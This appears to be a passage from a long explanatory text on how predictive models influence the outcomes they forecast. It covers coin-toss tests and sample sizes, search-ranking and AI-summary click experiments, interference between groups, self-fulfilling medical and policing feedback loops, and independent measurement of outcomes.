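Before it pays for a model, an institution may want to know whether predictions would influence people. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that assigns each person a prediction by coin toss. For example, a bank would give half its applicants the prediction "will repay" and half "will default", and staff would treat each prediction as real. The bank would later compare how many people in each group defaulted.

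The lender couldn't learn this from its own experts' predictions. The applicants they rate as risky may default more often simply because the experts are good at recognising people in financial difficulty. The coin toss rules out this explanation because it gives both groups the same mix of applicants.

Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate how many people such a test needs. If a is the share with the outcome after one prediction and b is the share after the other, the number per group is

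N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

The figure 3.841 is the threshold of the chi-squared test, a standard check on whether two shares differ by more than chance would explain. If the predictions have no influence, the test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. For rates of 30 and 33 per cent, a + b is 0.63 and a − b is −0.03, so

N = 3.841 × 0.8631 / 0.0018 ≈ 1,842.

But 1,842 people per group give only about an even chance of detecting this difference. Gower-Winter and Krempl derive the formula by calculating the test result for groups that match the true rates exactly, then choosing N so that this result just reaches the threshold. In a real test, the observed difference will fall below three points about half the time, and the test will then miss the influence.

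Researchers usually plan for an 80 per cent chance of detection, known as 80 per cent power. This takes roughly twice as many people as the formula gives, or about 3,760 per group in this example.

| Outcome rates after the two predictions | People per group by the formula | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 22 | about 42 |
| 30% and 40% | 175 | about 360 |
| 30% and 33% | 1,842 | about 3,760 |
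| 30% and 31% | 16,284 | about 33,300 |

Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of people needed. However many people a test includes, some influence will be too small to detect reliably. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these cases "regions of indistinguishability". With 1,000 people per group and an outcome rate of 30 per cent after one prediction, the region includes any increase of less than about four percentage points after the other prediction. The test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of about six points. It could therefore find no influence even if one prediction caused 30 more defaults per 1,000 applicants than the other.

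Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset made for studying this kind of influence, so they used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data, where chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only 1.4 per cent of the time, but they found no effect in the women's data. The effect on men's clicks was tiny and clicks were rare. The test detected the effect in only 52 per cent of repeated samples of 100,000 records from the men's data.

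The test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in roughly the same way. If a warning of default makes half the applicants more careful and drives the other half into debt, the effects may cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that in such cases a negative result can't rule out influence. The bank could run the test separately for each age or income group, but each test would then include fewer people.

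Effects can't cancel out if only wrong predictions have an effect and that effect always makes them come true. Suppose that if the bank predicted correctly, half the applicants would repay and half would default. If one wrong prediction in ten comes true, 55 per cent default after the prediction "will default" and 45 per cent after "will repay". By the formula, about 190 people per group would give an even chance of detecting this difference.

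The test is often harder to justify than a holdout group, because it gives people false predictions instead of withholding real ones. It would be wrong to choose at random which patients receive palliative care instead of treatment that might cure them. Even where the risks are smaller, the bank has to wait for loans to fall due, and its staff may trust a real model more than the test predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if influence is subtle and testing for it would be costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model unless other methods can detect the influence. This standard is demanding because observational methods usually need even more data.

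### Experiments without the operator's help

Researchers who can't change a search engine can still change how its results appear on a user's screen. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this with a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random and then displayed the results. Sometimes it left the page unchanged; otherwise it swapped two results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. It recorded the position of the result the participant clicked, but not the search terms.

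The study covered about 57,000 searches by 85 participants between September 2023 and January 2024. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its clicks by an average of 42 per cent, according to the summary. The detailed results show a fall from 43 to 24 per cent of searches, or about 44 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches with a shopping box, the combined effect of moving it down one place and showing ads and boxes was a 66 per cent reduction in its clicks. Only about 1 per cent of the clicks came from Bing, too few for firm conclusions.

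Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so a ranking could seem to predict users' choices even after a random swap. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that all these rankings were close to stable in the sense used for retrained models. But Google's usual first result also got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. Google's order therefore partly reflected what people wanted, but the clicks it received made it look more accurate than it was.

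The study was designed to measure performative power, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a system's operator can cause by changing the algorithm. If z₀ is a person's outcome under the current algorithm and zₐ is the outcome under an alternative a, then

performative power = maximum over a of the average of |z₀ − zₐ|.

Here each search counts as one case, and the outcome is 1 if the user clicks Google's usual first result and 0 otherwise. The fall from 43 to 24 per cent means performative power is at least 19 percentage points for these searches.

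It could be higher because the researchers tried only a few mild changes, whereas Google could make much larger ones. It could also be higher because the figure of 19 points is a net change, in which opposite effects cancel. Suppose that in 100 searches the swap leads 25 users to abandon the usual first result and six others to choose it. Clicks on that result fall by 19, but the swap changes 31 decisions. The definition counts all 31, because it averages the size of each change regardless of direction.

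This lower bound applies to the participants' own searches, and the researchers had chosen people they trusted and invited them personally or by email. The European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places, so the result is less likely to depend on these particular people. The Commission had fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service.

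Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also estimate how much of a rival service's traffic Google could redirect. They suppose that 80 per cent of the rival's visitors arrive through Google, and that 70 per cent of those come when the service is among the top two results. They assume an average loss of 53 per cent of those visits, which is 66 per cent reduced by a fifth to allow for the smaller effect on the second result. Multiplying the three figures gives about 30 per cent of the rival's traffic. Only the 66 per cent comes from the experiment, so the estimate would change with the rival's real traffic.

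In early 2026, Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen used a browser extension to study AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts on many result pages, in an experiment with 1,065 American participants. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, 396 of them saw Google as usual, 374 had the summaries hidden, and the rest used AI Mode, Google's conversational search. When a search triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to other websites an average of 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for those whose summaries were hidden. Agarwal and Sen put the drop in clicks at 39.8 per cent in an article for ProMarket.

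After two weeks the researchers swapped the participants' assignments. Clicks fell among people who now saw the summaries and rose among those who no longer did, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. This makes it unlikely that the groups simply had different habits. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain* reports that over 95 per cent of participants whose summaries were hidden noticed no change, so they probably weren't reacting to the experiment. The paper hasn't yet passed peer review, and its participants were all active desktop users of Chrome. The AI Mode results are weaker because some participants in that group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it.

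*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, had already found that users clicked a search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. But Agarwal and Sen found that Google showed summaries on 53 per cent of searches for information and only 15 per cent of searches for a particular website. Someone looking for a particular website is likely to click whether or not a summary appears, so the difference in clicks reflects both the summary's effect and the purpose of the search.

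Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* describes a second experiment, from August 2026, in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University tracked 1,100 people for a week. It also found that removing the summaries increased clicks. But Google changed the code of its result pages during the study, and the extension that hid the summaries stopped recognising them. It hid 90 per cent of them on the first day and none by the end, or 51 per cent overall. The groups were still random, but the difference between them understates the effect of hiding every summary. The extension lets outside researchers run such experiments without Google's permission, but an ordinary software update can stop it working partway through.

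They also can't see Google's estimate of how likely each user is to click. In the university's equation, they can measure the change caused by using a prediction, but not the prediction's original error. They would need the operator's records to measure that error, unless the system displays its forecasts, as a navigation app does.

### When influence reaches the holdout group

All these comparisons can go wrong if one person's treatment affects someone else. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that the arrangement of results in one search didn't affect how people behaved in another, and they kept their changes small partly for this reason. The European Commission's case file includes an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results. People who lose trust in a search engine may behave differently even when it shows its normal page.

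Interference, influence that reaches the holdout group through other people, markets or shared training data, can make a forecast seem more or less influential than it is. Suppose a union sends a forecast of 80 per cent participation in a strike to nine workers in ten. The rest, who are the holdout group, hear about it from colleagues or see them walk out, and join too. If 80 per cent of both groups strike, the comparison will show no influence, even though only 20 per cent would have joined after a low forecast. The forecast also looks accurate for workers who never received it, so the forecaster seems to have known what they would do without it, though it may not have.

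Competition can make a randomised test overstate a system's effect. Suppose 2,000 jobseekers compete for 1,000 vacancies and an employment agency uses a model to advise half of them. If 600 of the advised jobseekers and 400 of the others find work, the advice seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. But employers would have filled the same 1,000 vacancies without the advice, so it only changed who found work.

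Shared training data can connect a holdout group to other users, even if they never meet. A video platform might hide its recommendations from the holdout group but still make predictions for them with a model trained on everyone. If the recommendations have made other viewers more interested in cookery videos, the model will overestimate the holdout group's interest in them. The platform could train a separate model on the holdout group's data alone, but that model would have less data, and its accuracy wouldn't be a measure of the main model's. Hiding recommendations today also doesn't undo the effect of years of earlier ones, so a holdout group of new users is often more informative.

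One remedy is to randomise whole groups of people who affect one another. A navigation company could show its forecasts to every driver in some towns and to none in others. Drivers in the towns without forecasts would experience traffic as it is when nobody there uses them. The employment agency could choose entire local labour markets at random to receive its advice. If the advice only redistributes jobs, the same share of people will find work in markets with and without it.

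This takes many more people, because drivers in the same town share its roads, weather and employers. If each town contributes m people and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes lies between towns, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 1,000 people per town and ρ = 0.05, the factor is about 51. A company would need about 190 towns in each group, instead of 3,760 people, to detect the difference between 30 and 33 per cent with 80 per cent power.

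Researchers can measure interference by varying the share of people who receive the forecast. The employment agency could advise nobody in some markets, half the jobseekers in others and everyone in the rest. If jobseekers without advice do worse in markets where half receive it than in markets where nobody does, the advice has taken jobs from them. This design fails when influence crosses market boundaries, for example because people commute between markets or one model learns from all of them.

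Larger units contain more of this influence, but there are fewer of them. If a system reaches nearly everyone, no unit is outside its influence. Google could hide its rankings from a million random users, but those users would still visit websites designed to rank well on Google and talk to people who had searched there. Powermeter measured how much the first place influences people who have used search engines for years. It can't show what they would read if search engines had never existed.

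An operator can sometimes test a system's influence by switching it on and off for everyone on randomly chosen days. This could work for traffic forecasts if drivers' reactions disappear overnight. It doesn't work when people remember a forecast or form habits because of it, since the influence then carries over into days without the system. A national election is even harder to test, because it happens once and anyone who hasn't seen the forecast can hear about it from someone who has.

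## What the records of deployed systems show

Most institutions that use predictions never run a randomised test. A bank, hospital or school usually has only a file that lists, for each person, some facts about them, what happened later, and sometimes the prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an analyst can work out from such a file how much the predictions influenced people.

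### Why records alone rarely isolate a prediction's effect

Their causal diagram has three arrows. One runs from a person's recorded features to the prediction, because the model calculates the prediction from them. Another runs from the features directly to the outcome, since a student who has failed several courses may leave regardless of the university's prediction. The third runs from the prediction to the outcome and represents the prediction's influence. To measure that influence, the analyst needs to know what would have happened to a person with the same features after a different prediction.

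The difficulty is that a model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. Suppose a university's forecast of the chance that a student will leave is 10 per cent plus another 10 points for each failed course, and the departure rates match. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

departures = 10 + 10 × failed courses

departures = 5 + 5 × failed courses + 0.5 × forecast

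For students with three failed courses, the forecast is 40 per cent and both formulas give a departure rate of 40 per cent. But if a new model gave these students a forecast of 10 per cent, 40 per cent would still leave under the first formula and 25 per cent under the second. Records of a million more students would not show which formula is right, because every student with three failed courses would still have a forecast of 40 per cent. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that whenever the prediction is a fixed function of the features and has some influence on the outcome, that influence can't be determined from the records without further assumptions.

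Giving the predictions to a machine learning program as an extra input can make it less accurate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this with census data on people's characteristics and simulated incomes that depended partly on the predictions. When the predictions were a fixed linear function of those characteristics, the program attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. It then made larger errors when a new model made the predictions than a program trained without them.

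### Conditions that make separation possible

An analyst can separate the two effects if people with the same features sometimes receive different predictions. This happens when an organisation adds random noise to its predictions, whether to measure their influence or to protect people's privacy. Randomness in the decisions that follow predictions can also help. So can random error in the features, as when a test score measures a student's ability imperfectly, if the analyst knows enough about that error. Lenders can't easily create such variation, because regulation limits their freedom to assign interest rates at random.

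A forecast's influence can also be separated from the direct effect when the model is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose each failed course directly raises the departure rate by five points, but the model's forecast is four times the square of the number of failed courses. The forecasts for one, two and three failed courses are then 4, 16 and 36 per cent. If the departure rates are 7, 18 and 33 per cent, they exceed the direct effect by 2, 8 and 18 points. Each excess is half the forecast, so the influence is 0.5. But this assumes that each failed course adds the same direct effect. If a third failed course is more discouraging than the first, the same departure rates could appear without any influence from the forecast, and the records can't show which explanation is right.

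The remaining condition applies when the model sorts people into categories, such as low and high risk. People just on either side of the dividing line usually have similar features but get different labels, so a sudden change in outcomes at that line is evidence that the label had an effect.

In simulations that met one of these conditions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recovered the influence with a moderate number of records and only a little noise. Their errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old model's, so they recommend changing a deployed model gradually. Their diagram also assumes that predictions don't change people's features and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. All these methods work only if the institution saved its predictions, and few public datasets include them.

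### Pupils on either side of a risk threshold

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023 and calculated a risk score for middle-school pupils from more than 40 features, as Liu and colleagues describe. Twice a year, schools received a list that labelled each pupil green, yellow or red, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

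*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly a decade of data and models from this system. It compared pupils just above and just below a risk threshold that determined their label. These pupils are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates would probably be due to the label. To take invented figures, suppose the trend among lower-risk pupils suggests that 80 per cent of those just above the threshold for a red label would graduate without it. If 83 per cent graduate, the label has raised their graduation rate by about three points. The study suggested that the real system had little or no effect on graduation.

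A comparison like this measures the effect of a red label instead of a yellow one, and only for pupils near the threshold. Pupils whose risk is far above it may need more help than a school usually gives, or may benefit more from the help. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of having a warning system, since pupils on both sides of the threshold have a label. It is also unreliable if another programme uses the same threshold, or if staff can adjust a pupil's score to get the label they want.

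Competition for help can exaggerate the effect, as it did for the jobseekers, if a school moves its only counselling place from a yellow pupil to a red one. Small effects are also hard to detect because few pupils are close to the threshold. With 500 pupils on each side and a graduation rate of about 80 per cent, chance could produce a gap of five percentage points, so an analyst could miss a real effect of three.

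A small effect makes the scores easier to check, as it did for the Washington drivers, at least near the threshold. The reason the labels had so little effect is less clear. Liu and colleagues note that the state gave schools no rules for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what schools did. Schools may have given students very little help, or the help may not have worked. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites evidence from experiments elsewhere that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure.

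Even accurate scores may contain little information about individual pupils. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigated the system, that in highly segregated Wisconsin, data on whole schools or districts predict dropout just as reliably. If 5 per cent of pupils dropped out of one school and 30 per cent out of another, a model that gave every pupil their school's average would be calibrated and would rank pupils by risk fairly well, using no information about them except their school. In the version of the study published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues argue that targeting help by school could work just as well even if individual predictions were highly accurate.

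An average effect near zero could also hide harm to some pupils if others were helped, as in the university example. Kennise Perry, who attended public schools in Milwaukee and thinks they probably considered her high risk, told The Markup that such a label denies children a chance.

### Medical models that stay accurate while doing harm

Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model's AUC can rise after deployment because the model is harming patients.

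In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients the treatment would have helped. The table adds invented numbers.

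| Patients | Forecast survival | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the model now ranks patients better, because the difference between the groups has grown. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the better forecast and the share of deceased patients with the worse one. Under the new policy, those shares are 60 of 80 (0.75) and 80 of 120 (0.67), so the AUC is 0.71.

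Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a treatment policy based on a model's forecasts can harm patients without lowering the model's AUC. They consider a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the model forecasts a good outcome, such as survival, and the treatment never makes that outcome less likely, the AUC can't fall. The policy still does harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment worked for those who no longer receive it. In their simulations, harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually strong treatment effects.

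The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. The model's AUC is then about 0.62. If doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, both groups have 20 heart attacks and the AUC falls to 0.50. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was no better than guessing and might withdraw it, although the treatment it guided had prevented 20 heart attacks.

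An analyst who knows the previous policy can sometimes tell harm from benefit. In the radiotherapy example, the AUC could have risen because patients forecast to do well did better or because those forecast to do badly did worse. The first group's treatment hadn't changed, so the second group must have done worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this reasoning for finding out whether a hospital has already done harm, but don't recommend it for evaluating new models. The reasoning assumes that nothing else changed, although hospitals also get new drugs, staff and patients.

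The proof covers only two groups of patients who were previously under the same treatment policy, so it doesn't show how common such harm is. But the practice it describes exists. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance.

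### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

A calibration check would have found a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecast 40 per cent survival for patients of whom only 20 per cent survived. But a hospital that retrained the model on the new records would get forecasts of 60 and 20 per cent, which match the outcomes exactly. Retraining would remove the visible error but leave the harmful policy in place.

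*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a feedback loop could affect decisions about ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical case, a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 per cent chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10 per cent, so similar patients go without it and die. After retraining on data from 2020 to 2025, the model predicts a 0 per cent survival rate for such patients. If ECMO has improved and could now save some of them, the hospital's records won't show it.

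Some of the patients might have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" if it affects only how an outcome comes about and "transformative" if it changes the outcome itself. As with the coma patients, the records can't show which kind of prophecy this was.

Successful treatment skews a retrained model's forecasts in the other direction. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns staff when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose prompt treatment reduces the rate in a group from 40 to 20 per cent, and staff treat only patients with a forecast of at least 30 per cent. As with the school's tutoring threshold, every forecast for this group would be wrong. Retraining would make the forecasts alternate between 40 and 20 per cent, even though each version accurately described its training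 data.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and looking for patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or treated them despite a poor one. These cases are valuable but can mislead, because doctors may make exceptions for patients who look stronger than their forecast suggests. If doctors treat 10 of 200 patients with poor forecasts and five survive, that doesn't mean half of the other 190 would have survived with treatment.

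Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that predict each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 per cent chance of survival with treatment and 20 per cent without it. The hospital would then see who benefits, instead of assuming that patients with the best outlook benefit most. Developers ideally build these models from randomised trials. If they use ordinary records, they must assume the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

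### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Medical records usually show correctly whether a patient survived. Police records are less reliable because they depend on where officers look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes incidents that officers discover on patrol from incidents that residents report. PredPol, a system used in Los Angeles and other American cities, treats crime rather like earthquakes, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the forecast for its area. It therefore forecasts recorded crime, which may differ from actual crime.

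Ensign and colleagues build on a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who simulated police in Oakland, California, using PredPol to find drug crime. Lum and Isaac combined the city's police records with estimates of drug use based on public health data. The simulated software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved far away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

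Ensign and colleagues model police patrols with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the corresponding area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the urn starts with six red balls for area A and four black balls for area B, although the areas have equal amounts of crime, and the police discover a crime every day. The chance that they patrol A on the first day is 60 per cent. If they do, a red ball is added and the chance of patrolling A the next day rises to 64 per cent. If they go to B instead, it falls to 55 per cent. On average, the chance remains 60 per cent on every later day, so the data never correct the initial imbalance. In any one city, A's share of patrols eventually settles near a value that depends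 on the starting balls and chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

When crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. In the next example, officers discover a crime on 20 per cent of patrols in A and 40 per cent in B, so B has two-thirds of the crime. Each area starts with 10 recorded crimes, and the police make 100 patrols per round, divided between the areas according to the crimes recorded so far. The table shows average results.

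| Round | Patrols in B | New records in A | New records in B | B's share of all records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 66% |
| 3 | 66 | 7 | 26 | 70% |
| 4 | 70 | 6 | 28 | 73% |

After two rounds the records are almost right, but B's share of them then keeps rising towards 100 per cent. In the third round the police send 66 per cent of their patrols to B and make 79 per cent of their new records there. An analyst who compared these figures would conclude that the software was still underestimating crime in B, when its forecast was almost exactly right. Ensign and colleagues prove that even a small difference in crime is enough to send all patrols to one area eventually. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the second area ends up with every patrol, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

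They also ran the urn with the Oakland data. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents had 609, while a randomly chosen one had 7. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received only 61 per cent of the patrols shared between the two. But when the urn used only discovered incidents, the simulated police ended up sending every patrol there.

Police forces also use reports from victims, which don't depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues tested the effect of giving discovered and reported incidents equal weight. The patrols no longer all went to one area, but they still settled on the wrong shares. By their formula, area B in the table would receive 73 per cent of patrols in the long run, compared with 100 per cent without the reports and a correct share of 67 per cent. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the second area would receive about 54 per cent,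 less than two percentage points above its correct share.

Victims' reports can remove most of the error, especially where areas differ little. But Ensign and colleagues point out that predictive policing is most useful where areas differ a lot. They also assumed that residents of every area report the same share of crimes and that patrols don't affect reporting. In reality, reporting varies by area and type of crime, and drug use often has no victim to report it. In a simulation, PredPol remained vulnerable to the feedback loop even when the data included many reported incidents. These tests show what the software could do under stated assumptions, not what happened in any city that used it.

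Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards a larger share of discovered incidents in areas that police visit more often. Suppose police make 90 patrols in A and 10 in B, and discover a crime on half the patrols in each area. They record 45 crimes in A and five in B. If they keep 10 per cent of A's records and 90 per cent of B's, each area has 4.5 records left on average, which correctly shows that crime is equal in the two. In the Oakland simulations, this correction brought the urn model's patrols close to the correct shares. A police force can use it only if it knows how likely it was to patrol each area, which is another reason to save predictions. The correction also assumes that patrols affect only the records, so it would not account for crimes that patrols prevented.

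### Patterns that should lower trust

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions as their result on the AUC, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if doctors treat each group as they did before or if the change in treatment has no effect on that group's average outcome. So if a hospital reports that its model is as well calibrated after five years of use as when it was introduced, that is a poor recommendation. If the hospital also claims that acting on the forecasts has saved lives, either one of the claims is wrong or something else has hidden the change. Retraining is an obvious possibility, so an auditor should compare outcomes with the forecasts that staff actually saw, not with those of the latest version.

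An unchanged AUC gives even less information, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. It could stay the same even if a treatment policy lowered survival both for patients with good forecasts and for those with bad ones. The hospital needs to monitor survival itself, separately for each group.

Forecasts that become more extreme each time developers retrain a model deserve suspicion, particularly if staff give less help or attention to people with low forecasts. If predicted survival falls from 9 to 0 per cent, the disease may have become deadlier, or doctors may have stopped treating it. Counting the patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast helps to distinguish these explanations. If there have been none for years, recent records contain no evidence about whether the treatment would work for such patients, however many people the records cover.

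Another warning sign is that forecasts are more accurate where staff act on them than where staff ignore them. The imaginary police captain who sent extra officers to random "hotspots" found her forecasts confirmed, while her colleague who left patrols unchanged did not. In real organisations this comparison is less conclusive, because staff may act mainly on the forecasts they have good reason to believe. A sudden change in outcomes at a threshold is stronger evidence of influence. If pupils just inside the high-risk category drop out more often than the trend predicts, the label may be helping to make the forecast come true. If they drop out less often, the school may be helping them, and the model's apparent errors may be pupils who stayed because of that help.

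## Measuring the population independently of the system

Even a holdout group is of little use if the institution miscounts the outcome. Suppose the university's software counts students as having left if they haven't logged in for a month. It reports that 40 per cent have left, exactly as the model forecast. The enrolment office, which counts cancelled registrations, finds that only 30 per cent have left. The other 10 per cent had stopped logging in but were still attending lectures.

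In the earlier equation, F was the forecast, U the outcome without its use and O the observed outcome. If O now stands for the true outcome and M for the outcome the software reports, the visible gap has three parts:

F − M = (F − U) − (O − U) − (M − O).

The last bracket is the measurement error, which here is 10 points and hides the whole difference between the forecast and the true outcome. A measurement is independent if the forecasting system has not affected its collection, instrument or respondents. An independent measurement removes this error but can't separate the other two brackets. If the enrolment office had also counted 40 per cent, the university would know that the forecast had come true, but not whether its advisers had driven out students who would otherwise have stayed.

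### Four tests of independence

The most obvious test of independence is who collects the data. A company that sells forecasts and reports how they turned out can choose which outcomes to count and which results to publish. Even an honest company may look harder for mistakes in figures that make its product look bad.

An outside auditor also needs a way to measure the population that doesn't rely on the forecasting model. Suppose a model forecasts that 65 of 100 customer letters will be complaints. The auditor uses a copy of that model to classify the letters, and it labels 65 of them complaints. A person who reads them finds only 50, so the auditor has repeated the model's mistake despite having no ties to the company.

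The system may also have shaped respondents' answers before the survey. Whether this spoils the measurement depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If people have discussed a policy with a chatbot for months, a pollster can still measure what they think now. But their answers are poor evidence of whether the chatbot's forecast was right about their opinions before those conversations.

Finally, the person who judges the outcome may have seen the system's output. A doctor who reads "high risk of depression" in a patient's file may ask more questions about low mood and so record more of it. A second doctor who hasn't seen the file can assess the patient instead, so the first can still use the forecast in treatment.

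### Inferences about states of mind

These tests are hardest to pass when a system makes inferences about someone's mind. In *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, Kim (2026) considers a case in which a system infers anxiety from a person's language and changes its questions and advice to match, and the person's own account later agrees more closely with the system. Kim proposes how to interpret this agreement but reports no experiment.

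Kim separates four layers that an inference can change: the person's underlying condition, how they understand and report it, how they express it in words and behaviour, and how institutions treat them. For example, an employee might read in a wellbeing app that she is anxious. She might then become more anxious, or start to interpret ordinary tiredness as anxiety. She might adopt the app's vocabulary without feeling any different, or her employer might give her less responsibility even if she rejects the label.

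Her answers to a questionnaire depend on both her condition and her understanding of it. Software that analyses her messages measures her expression, and personnel records show how her employer treated her. A match between the app's inference and any one of these measures therefore doesn't show that the app correctly identified her condition.

People's standards can change between two questionnaires, a complication Kim traces to a 1980 paper by G. S. Howard. Suppose the employee rates her anxiety at 4 out of 10 before using the app and at 7 two months later. A researcher could ask her to rate the earlier period again. If she now rates it at 7 too, her standard may have changed while her condition stayed the same. This check relies on her memory, which the app may also have influenced.

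Kim recommends testing separately what happens when the system makes an inference, when it tells the person about it, and when somebody acts on it, much as the university did with its questionnaire, scores and tutoring. Kim also suggests giving some people the chance to reject or correct an inference. If they move towards the inference less than people without that chance, the system probably caused some of the agreement.

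Kim warns that a new questionnaire given after weeks of AI-guided self-interpretation is not independent, so researchers need to measure people before they start using the system. They can't recover that information later. The four layers are harder to apply in full because nobody can observe anxiety directly. Even a careful study may fail to separate a change in the condition from a change in how the person understands it.

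### Official statistics and administrative records

Enrolment registers, death certificates and tax records often pass the tests. The people who keep them usually have no stake in the forecast and were using the same definitions long before the system existed. These records also cover nearly everyone, including people who would never answer a survey.

Records are less independent of the system when the staff who act on its forecasts also write them, as the police do with crime. A useful check is whether the number could change without any change in what people do, as a count of arrests can but a count of deaths can't. Statisticians therefore also estimate crime by asking a random sample of residents whether they have been victims.

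Definitions can cause a similar problem. Suppose an employment agency uses a model to send 1,000 unemployed people to training courses, and the official count of unemployed people excludes anyone on a course. Registered unemployment falls by 1,000 before any of them has found work. Tax records of wages would better measure whether the courses helped.

Many administrative records appear months late. Researchers also can't use published totals to check forecasts about particular people. They must link each forecast to the person's record, which requires legal permission and care with privacy. Few records contain what people believe or feel, so researchers usually ask them.

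### Surveys and machine-written answers

In a probability survey, everyone in the population has a known chance of being selected, for example because researchers draw addresses at random. Many online surveys instead use panels of people who sign up to answer questions for money. These panels are cheap and fast, but some respondents may now be AI systems.

Suppose that 50 per cent of people would answer yes to a question, that an AI system answers yes 70 per cent of the time, and that 10 per cent of responses are machine-written. The survey then shows

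0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 52 per cent.

The survey's error is m(a − h), where m is the machine-written share of answers, a is the machine's rate of yes answers and h is the human rate. This error always moves the result towards the machine's rate. If the same AI system had forecast that 70 per cent of people would say yes, the forecast would be wrong by 20 points but would appear wrong by only 18 when checked against the survey.

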